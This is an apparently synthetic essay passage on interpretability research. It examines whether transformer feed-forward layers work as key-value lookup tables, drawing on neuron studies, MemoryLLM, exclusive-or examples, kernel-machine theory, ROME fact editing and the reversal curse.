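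The test is strict because it checks for one word from one sentence, and a value may favour another word that would have fitted just as well. The word that followed also tended to rank higher in the upper layers, even when it wasn't first. In the lower layers, the method may be at fault because it assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the final layer, which Geva and colleagues admit is naive.

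A few cells do look like table entries. Of the 100 values that gave the highest probability to their top token, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top token followed at least one of the cell's top 50 prefixes. One cell in layer 15 promotes "part", which followed 92% of its top prefixes, including one that ends with "owing in large". A cell in layer 16 promotes "line", which followed 84% of its top prefixes, including "one ship of the". But the token "jail" followed only 4% of the top prefixes of the cell that promotes it.

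### Hundreds of cells at once

A feed-forward layer combines the outputs of many neurons, and its top token usually differs from the top token of every one of them. This is probably the most important finding for the lookup question. Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 prefixes from text outside the training set through the model. A typical prefix activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in each layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000. The researchers then compared the top token of each layer's output with the top token of each of its neurons. In every layer, the two didn't match for any neuron on at least 68% of the prefixes.

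It may seem odd that a sum of predictions can favour a word that no single prediction favours. But it takes only two cells. Suppose both have a coefficient of 1, and their values add the following amounts to the logits of three words:

| | "while" | "moment" | "day" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cell | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Second cell | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The layer's output ranks "moment" first because each of the stored values it combines ranks that word second. The output need not lie between the stored values, as an attention head's output must, because the coefficients don't have to sum to one.

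When at least one cell agreed with the layer on the predicted token, that token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the prefix was shorter than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model may have "cached" very common patterns in individual cells. The answer to our first question therefore varies with the input. The model seems to store something close to a full answer for a few stock phrases, but only parts of one for most text.

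The layers combine in a similar way. At any depth, one can read off the stream's top token, which is the one the model would predict if it stopped there. In about a third of cases, the top token in the bottom few layers already matched the model's final prediction, and the share rose quickly from layer 10 onward. Most of the time a feed-forward layer left the stream's top token unchanged, although the layer's own top token was usually different. When the stream's top token did change, the new one was rarely the layer's own and more often a token that neither had ranked first. Geva and colleagues conjecture that the layer may act as a veto, lowering the leading candidate so that another overtakes it.

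They examined by hand 100 cases in which the last layer caused such a change. In 66, the new word was unrelated to the old one, as when "people" changed to "same". In the other 34, the two words were related, as when "gastric" changed to "stomach".

A defender of the lookup view could say that adding up several hundred entries is still very simple. This seems fair for a single layer but is less convincing over sixteen, because each layer's sum helps determine which cells are active in the next, whereas Block's machine makes only one search per reply.

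### Neurons with several meanings

The main objection concerns the labels given to neurons. Of the 25 top prefixes for one neuron in layer 5, 21 end in "press", but the word's meaning varies from a player pressing a button to a wrestler's "Gorilla press" to a company's bad press. Two more prefixes end in "switched", and the student could fit neither into a pattern. The "press" prefixes at least share a word, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons.

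A label based on top examples can also miss most of what a cell does. If 10% to 50% of a layer's cells are active on a typical input, the average cell is active on roughly a tenth of all inputs or more. In this training set, that is over ten million prefixes, and a student saw 25 of them. If the layer-1 cell in the table above is at all typical, the word "substitutes" accounts for almost none of its activity.

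A cell adds its value in proportion to its coefficient, so a label based on its top examples describes the inputs on which the cell contributes most. This is arguably a good reason to use those examples, but hundreds of weak contributions may together outweigh a few strong ones.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2025) used eight automatic measures to compare the original feed-forward neurons in five models with sparse autoencoders, the standard remedy for polysemantic neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, in the hope that each item has one meaning.

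For one of these measures, a language model writes a label describing what seems to activate a neuron, then uses the label to predict whether the neuron will be active on new text. A perfect score is 1.

| | Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Feed-forward cells | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Feed-forward cells, ten strongest only | 0.77 | 0.81 |
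| Feed-forward cells with random weights | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The ordinary neurons score a little lower than the autoencoder, and in Gemma they barely beat a layer with random weights. If we keep only the ten most active neurons on each input and set the others to zero, the labels become almost as good as the autoencoder's, so strong activity is easier to describe than weak activity. But this strong activity, which we can label well, reproduces only 16% of the variation in the layer's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama.

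The two methods scored similarly on most of the other measures. The feed-forward cells did better on one, because they were less likely to split a simple concept, such as words that begin with S, across many cells. The autoencoder was better at separating properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession, though the scores for this were very unstable.

One of the researchers also judged 50 cells and 50 autoencoder features from Gemma by hand, without knowing which were which, using the ten texts that activated each one most. The researcher found no clear pattern for 36 of the cells and 35 of the features, whereas in the earlier result every cell had at least one pattern. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models differ and the earlier result counted a pattern if it appeared in just three texts out of 25. Still, it would be unwise to assume that nearly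 every cell in a current model has a readable label. The title's phrase "nearly as interpretable" is accurate, but it doesn't imply that either the cells or the features are very interpretable.

It is also unclear whether the cleaner features are in the model. The researchers compared Gemma's 9,216 feed-forward cells with the features of a transcoder, which is related to the autoencoder but learns to imitate the whole layer. Only 527 cells closely matched a feature, and 3,780 didn't match any feature even moderately. The transcoder may have split mixed cells into simpler parts or produced features that the model doesn't have, and the comparison can't show which.

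I think the objection succeeds against one reading of the key-value claim and leaves another intact.

The key-value formula still holds if a key matches five unrelated things, and a memory can store its contents in overlapping combinations of cells. Experiments that edit a stored fact by changing these weights don't depend on each cell having one meaning either. But it is wrong to picture a cell as a row in a table, with one condition and one answer. Current models such as Gemma and Llama fit that picture even less well, because they compute each coefficient as the product of two match scores. When the product is negative, the cell subtracts its value from the stream.

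### A feed-forward memory that fits in a table

Cells are hard to label partly because their input mixes the current token with everything that attention has added to it. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, removed the mixture by changing the architecture. In their model, every feed-forward layer reads the token's original embedding x₀ instead of the current stream x. Layer L then computes

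new x = x + Attention(x) + FFN(x₀)

where FFN is that layer's own feed-forward network. It receives the same input for "bank" whether the text is about rivers or money, and only attention can take account of the difference.

The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so each feed-forward layer has only 128,256 possible inputs. After training, one can compute the output for every token once, store the results, and discard the feed-forward weights. This leaves a literal lookup table, in which each token is the exact address of a stored output. For a model with 24 layers and about 1.2 billion parameters, the table contains 6.3 billion numbers and takes up 12.6 gigabytes. That is nearly eight times as many numbers as the roughly 800 million weights it replaces.

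Jaiswal and colleagues grouped tokens by the cells they activate in the network behind the table, and found clusters of punctuation marks, personal names and places. The table lookup does not use this similarity. The layer matches by degree when it runs as a network and exactly when it runs as a table, but the results are identical. A table can replace the network because the layer's possible inputs are few enough to list. The inputs to an ordinary feed-forward layer cannot be listed this way because they change with the context.

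Giving up the context has a price. Jaiswal and colleagues measured it in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better (a perplexity of 20 corresponds to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens). They trained each model on 50 billion tokens:

| Model | Total parameters | Perplexity on C4 (web text) | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 737 million | 19.7 | 25.5 |
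| MemoryLLM | 737 million | 22.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary transformer | 265 million | 23.2 | 32.2 |

At equal size, perplexity rises by about 12% on web text and 18% on Wikipedia. However, the larger MemoryLLM, which keeps only 245 million parameters in active use once its tables are in storage, outperforms the ordinary model with 265 million. Tables of single tokens are evidently useful, but they are a poor substitute for layers that can use the context. The model in *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (Zanarini, Ferrari and Lamma, 2026) also has a more legible memory but worse perplexity, at 36.6 against 26.9 for a somewhat larger ordinary model.

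Jaiswal and colleagues also tried to find out what their token memory is for by scaling down its contribution. At half strength, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 36% to 11%, and accuracy on easy science questions fell from 52% to 32%. Accuracy fell much less on tasks that they class as reasoning. They conclude that the memory matters more for recall than for reasoning. Some of this evidence is weak, because the model scored only 52% at full strength on one of the reasoning tasks, where guessing gives 50%, so its accuracy had little room to fall. A test of everyday physical knowledge is more persuasive, because accuracy fell only from 70% to 68%.

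In a second design, they returned about three-eighths of the feed-forward parameters to a component that reads the stream in the usual way, and kept the rest as a table. This hybrid had 1.2 billion parameters in total and, after training on 150 billion tokens, performed nearly as well as an ordinary transformer of the same size. So more than half of the feed-forward parameters could serve as a literal table of tokens with little loss in performance, provided that the others still had access to the context.

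## Two exclusive-or networks: why any layer can be written as a memory

A table can replace MemoryLLM's feed-forward layers, but that doesn't mean the layers worked as tables before the replacement. The difference is easy to see with exclusive-or, a function with only four possible inputs. It takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

A feed-forward layer can compute exclusive-or in more than one way. One network has four memory cells, with values 1, 1, 0 and 0:

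1·relu(x₁ − x₂) + 1·relu(x₂ − x₁) + 0·relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0·relu(1 − x₁ − x₂)

Another, which I will call the cancelling network, has two cells, with values 1 and −2:

1·relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2·relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| Input | Coefficients in the four-cell network | Output | Coefficients in the cancelling network | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
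| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 2, 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

In the four-cell network, each input activates exactly one cell, and the output is that cell's value, so the network is a lookup table with four rows. The cancelling network has no row for (1, 1). That input activates both of its cells, and their contributions cancel to produce the answer.

Yet both networks fit the key-value formula. (If we add a third input that is always 1, the constants become part of the keys.) In fact every two-matrix layer fits it, because matrix multiplication guarantees that the output is

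f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + …

whatever numbers the matrices contain. A single cell, relu(x₁ + x₂) with a value of 1, adds any two positive numbers. It has a key and a value, but it would be absurd to say that it looks up the sum. If fitting the formula were enough to make a layer a lookup table, no layer could fail to be one. We can call this the triviality objection.

The two networks also differ on inputs other than bits. At (½, ½), no cell in the four-cell network is active, so it outputs 0, while the cancelling network outputs 1.

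Even the four-cell network is less clearly a table than it looks. Two of its values are 0, so we can delete those cells without changing any output, and the network then returns 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1) by default. *Locas* points out in an appendix that we can likewise add any number of cells with zero values to a layer. We can also divide a ReLU cell's key by a positive number and multiply its value by the same number. The layer's outputs stay the same, but the cell stores a different value. So the number and contents of a layer's entries depend partly on how we write the layer down.

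Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, use the two remaining cells to build a network that determines whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The network takes the exclusive-or of neighbouring bits in pairs, then does the same to the results until one bit is left. For 128 bits, this takes seven rounds, while a table would need 2¹²⁸ rows, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Each exclusive-or could be a lookup in a four-row table, but the whole network is clearly an algorithm rather than a table because it composes these steps.

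### A layer as a record of its training

A layer can also be written as a memory whose entries are the examples that trained it. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) applies this method to linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix W. The mathematics dates from the 1960s.

Suppose that gradient descent trains the layer. At each step t, the layer receives an input xₜ, and training produces an error signal eₜ, which is the direction in which the layer's output should move to reduce the loss, scaled by the learning rate. The update adds the product eₜxₜ^T to W. If the initial matrix was W₀, then after T steps

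W = W₀ + e₁x₁^T + … + e_Tx_T^T

Wx = W₀x + (x₁·x)e₁ + … + (x_T·x)e_T

The second line is attention without the softmax. The new input x is the query, the training inputs are the keys, and the error signals are the values. The equation is exact, so in this sense the layer retains all of its training. If x is at right angles to every training input, training contributes nothing and the output is W₀x.

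Irie and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and recorded every input to every layer. With 3,000 updates of 128 images each, this gave 384,000 key-value pairs per layer. For each test image, they then added up the attention on the training images of each digit. When the network classified an image correctly, the correct digit had the most attention in the last layer about 85% of the time. The best single matches were less reliable. One image of a 6 matched some training images of 0 as strongly as it matched any 6.

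In another experiment, they trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothes, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. The memory still held all the digit examples, and ignoring the pairs from the clothes stage would have restored the original accuracy. But the digits also matched pictures of clothes, so the network classified one clear "1" as a 3, the label it had learned for dresses.

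They also tried a small recurrent language model, an older type. Given a sentence beginning "Her principal" about a warship, the model attended most to passages about other warships, such as one containing "Her main battery guns", and little to a similarly structured sentence about the singer Nina Simone's first hit.

A trained layer can be written as a memory of its training data without looking that data up when it runs. The values in the memory are corrections rather than answers, and later corrections may reverse the effect of an earlier one. When Irie and colleagues call the two forms equivalent, they mean only that the outputs are equal. The network that classifies a digit multiplies by W and has no access to the 384,000 pairs. The two forms therefore reach the same result by different processes, which matters because Block's argument is about the processing that produces an answer.

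The triviality objection also applies here. If gradient descent trained the cancelling network, we could write each of its matrices in this form, but the network would still get its answer for (1, 1) by subtraction. Irie and colleagues note that the attention form of a matrix isn't unique either. They prefer theirs because it connects a prediction to particular training examples. That is a good reason to use it, but it doesn't show that the layer searches through those examples.

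### Are trained networks kernel machines?

Pedro Domingos had made a bolder claim about whole networks in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). A kernel machine, like the kernel smoother in the house-price example, memorises its training data and compares each new input with every example. Its formula is

f(x) = b + a₁K(x, x₁) + … + a_NK(x, x_N)

where K is the kernel, or similarity function, and each training example has a fixed coefficient a. Domingos concluded that deep networks do approximately this, and he presented it as a challenge to the view that they discover new representations of their data.

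His kernel measures how similarly the network's outputs for two inputs depend on its weights. For each input, the gradient lists how much the output would change if we nudged each weight. The dot product of two gradients is large when the same nudges affect both outputs. A training step that corrects the output for one example therefore moves the output for x in proportion to this dot product. If we add all these changes over training to the network's initial output for x, we get its final output for x.

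The coefficients of an ordinary kernel machine don't depend on x, but Domingos's do, and so does b, the untrained network's output for x. He acknowledges this, and Courtois and colleagues find the dependence "difficult to interpret". It is also a serious problem for the lookup reading, because a memory whose contents vary with the input isn't much like a list of stored examples.

The proof also assumes that training moves the weights in infinitely small steps. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, found that the steps used in practice introduce significant errors. They also object that Domingos's formula describes an ensemble of kernel machines rather than a single one. Their own version follows the actual steps and is exact, but it reduces to a single kernel machine only under two further conditions. The network must start with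 the same output for every input, which they arrange by setting the final layer's weights to zero. The rate at which the loss changes with the output must also stay constant throughout training, which is true of a standard classifier if the conversion to log probabilities is treated as part of the network.

Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend the claim to common training methods, including Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Their result describes the network's average output over random choices of training batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate. It assumes smooth functions, so it does not cover our two exclusive-or networks, which use ReLU. They interpret training as storing information in a "feature-space memory", from which the network retrieves by similarity.

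This memory differs from a table in that training changes its similarity function, so two inputs that look nothing alike can become close neighbours. An older theory treats this function, the kernel, as fixed, which is justified for infinitely wide networks. Guo and colleagues point out that the equivalence to a fixed kernel fails for networks of finite width, and that the best real networks clearly outperform their fixed-kernel counterparts.

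Courtois and colleagues tested what the kernel claim implies for new inputs. In one task, each input was a string of 64 bits with exactly two ones, and the network had to classify it by whether the middle position lay between them. There are 2,016 such strings. They trained the network on 1,024 examples using plain gradient descent, the method in Domingos's theorem, and it classified all 2,016 correctly. Comparing a string with its nearest neighbours would not have been enough, because strings at the same distance from it can have different answers.

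A larger network, trained on 10,000 outlines of shapes, did less well on the harder task of filling in their interiors. Its answers overlapped with the correct ones by 99.8% on ordinary test shapes, but by only 51% on a more convoluted shape. The network had evidently not learned the simple rule that solves every case: go along each row and switch between outside and inside at each crossing of the outline.

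Courtois and colleagues read such failures as support for Domingos's view that networks merely interpolate between known examples. Domingos's theorem doesn't explain the failures, because it applies just as well to the network that answered all 2,016 strings correctly. It also doesn't cover the more complicated training method used for the larger network. His result does rule out the assumption that training will find a general rule whenever the network can represent one. Courtois and colleagues' parity experiments also contradict that assumption. A network of width 2 can represent the exact solution, but training never found it at widths below 8 unless the network started very close to it. At width 8 and above, a network trained on strings with 10 ones made almost no errors on strings with 20. Changing the architecture slightly made training fail again.

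### What the description has to add

The key-value description tells us something about a particular layer only if it comes with claims that could be false. One such claim is that only a few cells are active on each input. The four-cell network passes this test, but the cancelling network nearly does too, since three of its four inputs activate at most one cell. Sparse activity alone is therefore weak evidence.

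Calling a layer a memory is more informative if each cell's value means something on its own. Each value in the four-cell network is the answer to a question, but the −2 in the cancelling network makes sense only together with the other cell. The neuron studies found some cells in language models whose values clearly favour a fitting word, but also that a layer's output usually depends on many cells at once.

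The most demanding requirement is that edits have predictable effects. By changing the four values in the four-cell network, we can produce any of the 16 possible functions from two bits to one, and each change affects a single row. Changing the values in the cancelling network can produce only four of these functions: exclusive-or, "and", "or", and always 0. Its answers for (0, 1) and (1, 0) are the same whatever values we choose. If we change the value 1 to 3, three of the four answers change.

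But if we change the −2 to −1, only the answer for (1, 1) changes, from 0 to 1. Someone who tried only this edit might conclude that the network stores its answers in a table. A convincing test has to try many edits and check the answers that ought to stay the same.

One reply to the triviality objection is that a description that doesn't distinguish one layer from another is still useful if it helps engineers edit a model or build a better one. *Locas* is good evidence for this view. It adds new key-value pairs, or slots, while the model reads a long text. In one version, the new key is the layer's current input, and the new value is the direction that would make the observed token more likely. When a similar input comes up again, the slot pushes the output in that direction. *Locas* pairs inputs with corrections as Irie and colleagues' formula does, but uses the pairing as a way to write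 to memory.

For current models, whose cells multiply two match scores, a second version copies both sets of input weights from existing cells, sets the new values to zero and trains from there. The experimenters compared ways of choosing 64 cells per layer in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. These are the perplexities on books with 200,000 tokens of context:

| Starting point for the new slots | Perplexity |
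|---|---|
| No new slots | 20.50 |
| Random numbers | 19.90 |
| Copies of the least active cells | 19.08 |
| Copies of randomly chosen cells | 19.06 |
| Copies of the most active cells | 19.04 |

The design slightly outperforms a method that modifies the model's existing matrices, while adding less than a sixth as many parameters. Writing to new slots also did little damage to what the model already knew. After the model had memorised a whole book, its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 60.4% to 60.2%. It fell to 59.8% with the other method.

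But the table gives little support to the idea that each key is the address of particular content. If keys were addresses, copying the cells that respond most to the text should work much better than copying those that respond least. The difference is only 0.04, and most of the benefit comes from starting with trained keys of any kind. Later training adjusts the copied keys, which may hide part of the advantage of copying the most responsive cells.

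The slots are also a poor substitute for the text. On questions about a single fact from a long conversation, the same model scored 37.3% with the conversation in its context and 5.6% without it. Adding the new slots raised these scores to 41.6% and 6.8%. The slots helped the model use a conversation that was still in its context, but stored very little that it could recall without it.

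## Editing a fact: moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

If a trained model stores facts like entries in a phone book, changing one entry should change one answer and little else. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried making such a change with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). Their best-known edit changed the model's location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome.

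A successful edit could support three claims. The weakest is that some identifiable part of the model is responsible for the fact. A stronger claim is that the model stores the fact as an entry separate from other facts. The strongest is that the model answers by looking up that entry. The evidence for these claims differs a lot, though they are easy to confuse.

### Tracing a fact to the middle layers

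Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to decide where to edit. They ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, they record the model's activity at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model will probably get the answer wrong.
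3. In the last run, they add the noise again but restore the clean activity at one token and one layer. They then measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward contribution at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

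"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that the middle feed-forward layers take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it. Attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

If this is right, the model takes more than one step to retrieve its answer, unlike Block's machine, which uses a single lookup. At "Needle", the model doesn't yet have access to the words "is in downtown", so the feed-forward layers can't single out the subject's location. As the blog post *But is it really in Rome?* explains, they have to supply many facts about the subject, and attention selects the relevant one once the rest of the prompt is available.

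### Writing a new value for a key

ROME changes only W, the second matrix of one feed-forward layer. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which a key is the whole list of coefficients that the layer computes for a subject, not the input weights of a single neuron. The value is the vector that W returns for that list.

To get the key k\* for the Eiffel Tower, they put 50 short random texts before the name and average the coefficients at its last token. They then use gradient descent to find a value v\* that makes the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that it remains a tower. Finally, they change W so that it returns v\* for k\*. The simplest way to do this is

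new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)k\*^T / (k\*·k\*)

If we multiply the new matrix by k\*, the old output Wk\* cancels, leaving v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by the same correction, v\* − Wk\*, multiplied by (k\*·k)/(k\*·k\*), so the output for a key at right angles to k\* stays the same. ROME refines the formula using statistics from Wikipedia, so that the edit changes the outputs for keys from ordinary text as little as possible.

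This edit is less self-contained than correcting a line in a phone book. The change has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single vector, but it can alter every number in the matrix. The "entry" is a direction in the layer's activity, and entries with overlapping directions affect one another.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on a collection of false facts called CounterFact. An edit succeeded if the new answer became more probable than the old one. They also tested paraphrases, and neighbouring subjects for which the old answer should stay the same (the Louvre should remain in Paris). These are the success rates for GPT-2 XL:

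| | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning also made the model give the new answer, but it corrupted many neighbouring facts. ROME did much better on both paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and its edits also changed answers to related questions. Meng and colleagues report that, after the edit moved the tower to Rome, the model gave suitable answers to a question about travelling there from Berlin and suggested nearby sights in Rome.

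### Does the edit find the original fact?

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that ROME and its successor normally edit.

They edited each fact at several layers and measured what share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved. The average was 99% at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects there (correlation −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only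 94.8%.

Most of that 94.7% probably reflects the poor results in the last layer. Where nearly every edit works, there is little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and other measures of success, including paraphrases. Tracing was hardly more useful for erasing a fact, although knowing where the fact is should help with that.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that some of them happen to do so. Since every layer adds to the same stream, an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. ROME may therefore be overriding the original fact rather than changing it where it is stored. Its success shows that a layer can control the model's answer, but doesn't show that the layer stored the original fact.

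The evidence that facts have a location therefore has to come from tracing, which shows that certain states carry information about the subject. Tracing doesn't identify a single layer, because in practice researchers restore the feed-forward outputs of several adjacent layers together. Hase and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to models larger than GPT-J.

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) had proposed a much more precise location. It used gradients to find the few neurons that contribute most to a fact, and reported that suppressing or amplifying them changed how strongly the model expressed that fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* In BERT, they found a neuron that contributes to "these" and "those". Suppressing it lowered the probability of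 plural words such as "several", but also of "scattered", which isn't a plural form and only tends to come before plural nouns.

Silencing such neurons reversed the model's choice between grammatical and ungrammatical forms in at most 5.2% of cases. Reported success rates for facts range from 1.7% to 47.9%, depending on the model and the test. So a few neurons can influence an answer without storing it.

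Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of "token expression" rather than knowledge. This is a good objection to the name "knowledge neuron", but a much weaker one to the lookup view, because a lookup table doesn't need to contain knowledge in any demanding sense. One might expect it to contain brittle associations between words.

### Thousands of edits

When a memory's entries overlap, unlike those in a phone book, each correction can disturb earlier ones, so the risk can grow with the number of edits. According to *But is it really in Rome?*, ROME could make only about ten edits before the model's performance declined. MEMIT, a successor that spreads the changes over several layers, could make thousands.

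MEMIT can write many facts at once, but in practice corrections arrive one after another. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still identifies two main problems with editing facts in sequence. New edits make the model lose old ones, and enough edits can damage its general abilities so badly that it becomes unusable.

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) finds that repeated edits damage a model's general abilities by gradually distorting the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly. Filtering out the part of each edit that interferes with these directions helps preserve those abilities. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that methods that survive long sequences of edits share a normalisation step, which limits the size of successive changes and moves them toward right angles to one another. Performance collapses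 immediately without this step.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, restrict each edit to a sparse circuit that they identify beforehand. They report that Gemma 2, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models kept their performance on tests of general knowledge and mathematics after 3,000 successive edits, while the other methods they tried eventually caused collapse.

Editing several facts about the same subject is particularly difficult. In ROME the key represents only the subject, so the tower's location and height share a key and have to fit into one value. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduces RoSE, a method for such edits, and tests it on sequences of them. On Llama-3.1-8B, its overall score was 67.3% after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40.

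So engineers can make thousands of corrections, but only if they take care that the corrections don't interfere with each other. This suggests that facts are only partly separate entries. Engineers can change one fact while mostly preserving the others, but the facts share the same weights.

### Facts that follow from the edit

Someone who learned that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also conclude that it wasn't in Paris. They might not know how to revise every related belief, such as whether Gustave Eiffel built it in Rome or someone moved it there later.

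*But is it really in Rome?* found no such consistency in its informal tests of the edited model. The edit took effect only when the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When a prompt about Rome left out the name, the model wrote about the Colosseum, and it placed the tower in Paris or Rome depending on the wording. Similarly, an edit about where "cheese" comes from had no effect on "fromage", though it sometimes affected "cheddar". Keys match by degree here, but similarity between keys isn't the same as a logical connection between facts.

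Niu and colleagues found the same problem when they changed Canada's capital to Rome. GPT-2 XL completed the edited sentence correctly but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After they changed the person who treats a "toothache" from a dentist to a lawyer, the model still wrote that a dentist treats "tooth pain". In their larger tests, at least 96% of edits worked on the original prompt. Only about a quarter carried over to the reversed statement in GPT-2 XL, and a third in LLaMA-2 7B. With synonyms, 52% and 58% carried over. The reversed test can be harsh, because Rome really is the capital of Italy and the edit doesn't contradict that.

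Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested consequences that take several steps. In one example, they make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow, his employer, to Beijing. The headquarters of the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator should then be in Beijing. They counted a question as correct if the model answered any of three wordings. These are the results for GPT-J:

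| | Edited facts recalled | Multi-step questions | Multi-step questions, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The model could recall most of the new facts but could rarely use them to answer multi-step questions. The comparison with the unedited model is a little unfair, since the training text may contain some of the original multi-step answers. Accuracy rose when the model wrote out its reasoning, especially after ROME edits. This makes sense if the new fact is an isolated entry that the model looks up by the subject's name, because writing the intermediate answer puts that name into the text.

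Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a broader test from about 5,000 edits. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, that person should also have Prince as a sibling, the new sibling should appear under Prince's full name, Prince Roger Nelson, and Prince's mother should not change. The three editing methods they tried did poorly on most of the test's criteria. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of them, though it was far from perfect.

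This comparison suggests that the models could work out at least some of the consequences, so the failure lay partly in the method of writing to the weights. Later work hasn't settled which consequences are hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on two-step questions, while *ChainEdit* (2025) describes logical implications as the most challenging.

These tests show that ROME and similar methods write isolated entries. They are weaker evidence that the model's original facts are isolated, because those facts would have appeared in many training sentences, often along with their consequences. To find out whether the original facts are isolated, we need to test facts that a model learned through ordinary training.

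### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided such a test. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the researchers invented celebrities and trained models on sentences that gave each one's name and description in a fixed order, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They then gave the models the description and checked how likely the models were to produce the name. The right name was no more likely than a random one.

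A person who remembered the sentence could usually say who directed the film. The model has the same limitation as a phone book, which makes it easy to find a number from a name but not a name from a number.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) say that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most things are rarely mentioned in ordinary text. Their remedy is to train on every passage both forwards and backwards, while keeping the words within names and other chosen phrases in their original order.

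The main cause seems to be the training objective. When a model reads the sentence about Daphne Barrington from left to right, it learns to predict the film from the name but never the name from the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which has a different training objective, and 0% for Llama.

Two papers from 2026 support this explanation and show that the failure persists under standard training. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* used controlled data to separate word order from meaning. It found that models could handle inverse relations, and that training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* claims to overcome the problem in left-to-right models by only adding suitable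 examples to the training data. So transformers can avoid the reversal curse.

Some apparent failures to reverse a statement are also correct. "A dog is an animal" doesn't imply that an animal is a dog, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a statement doesn't always give a valid test.

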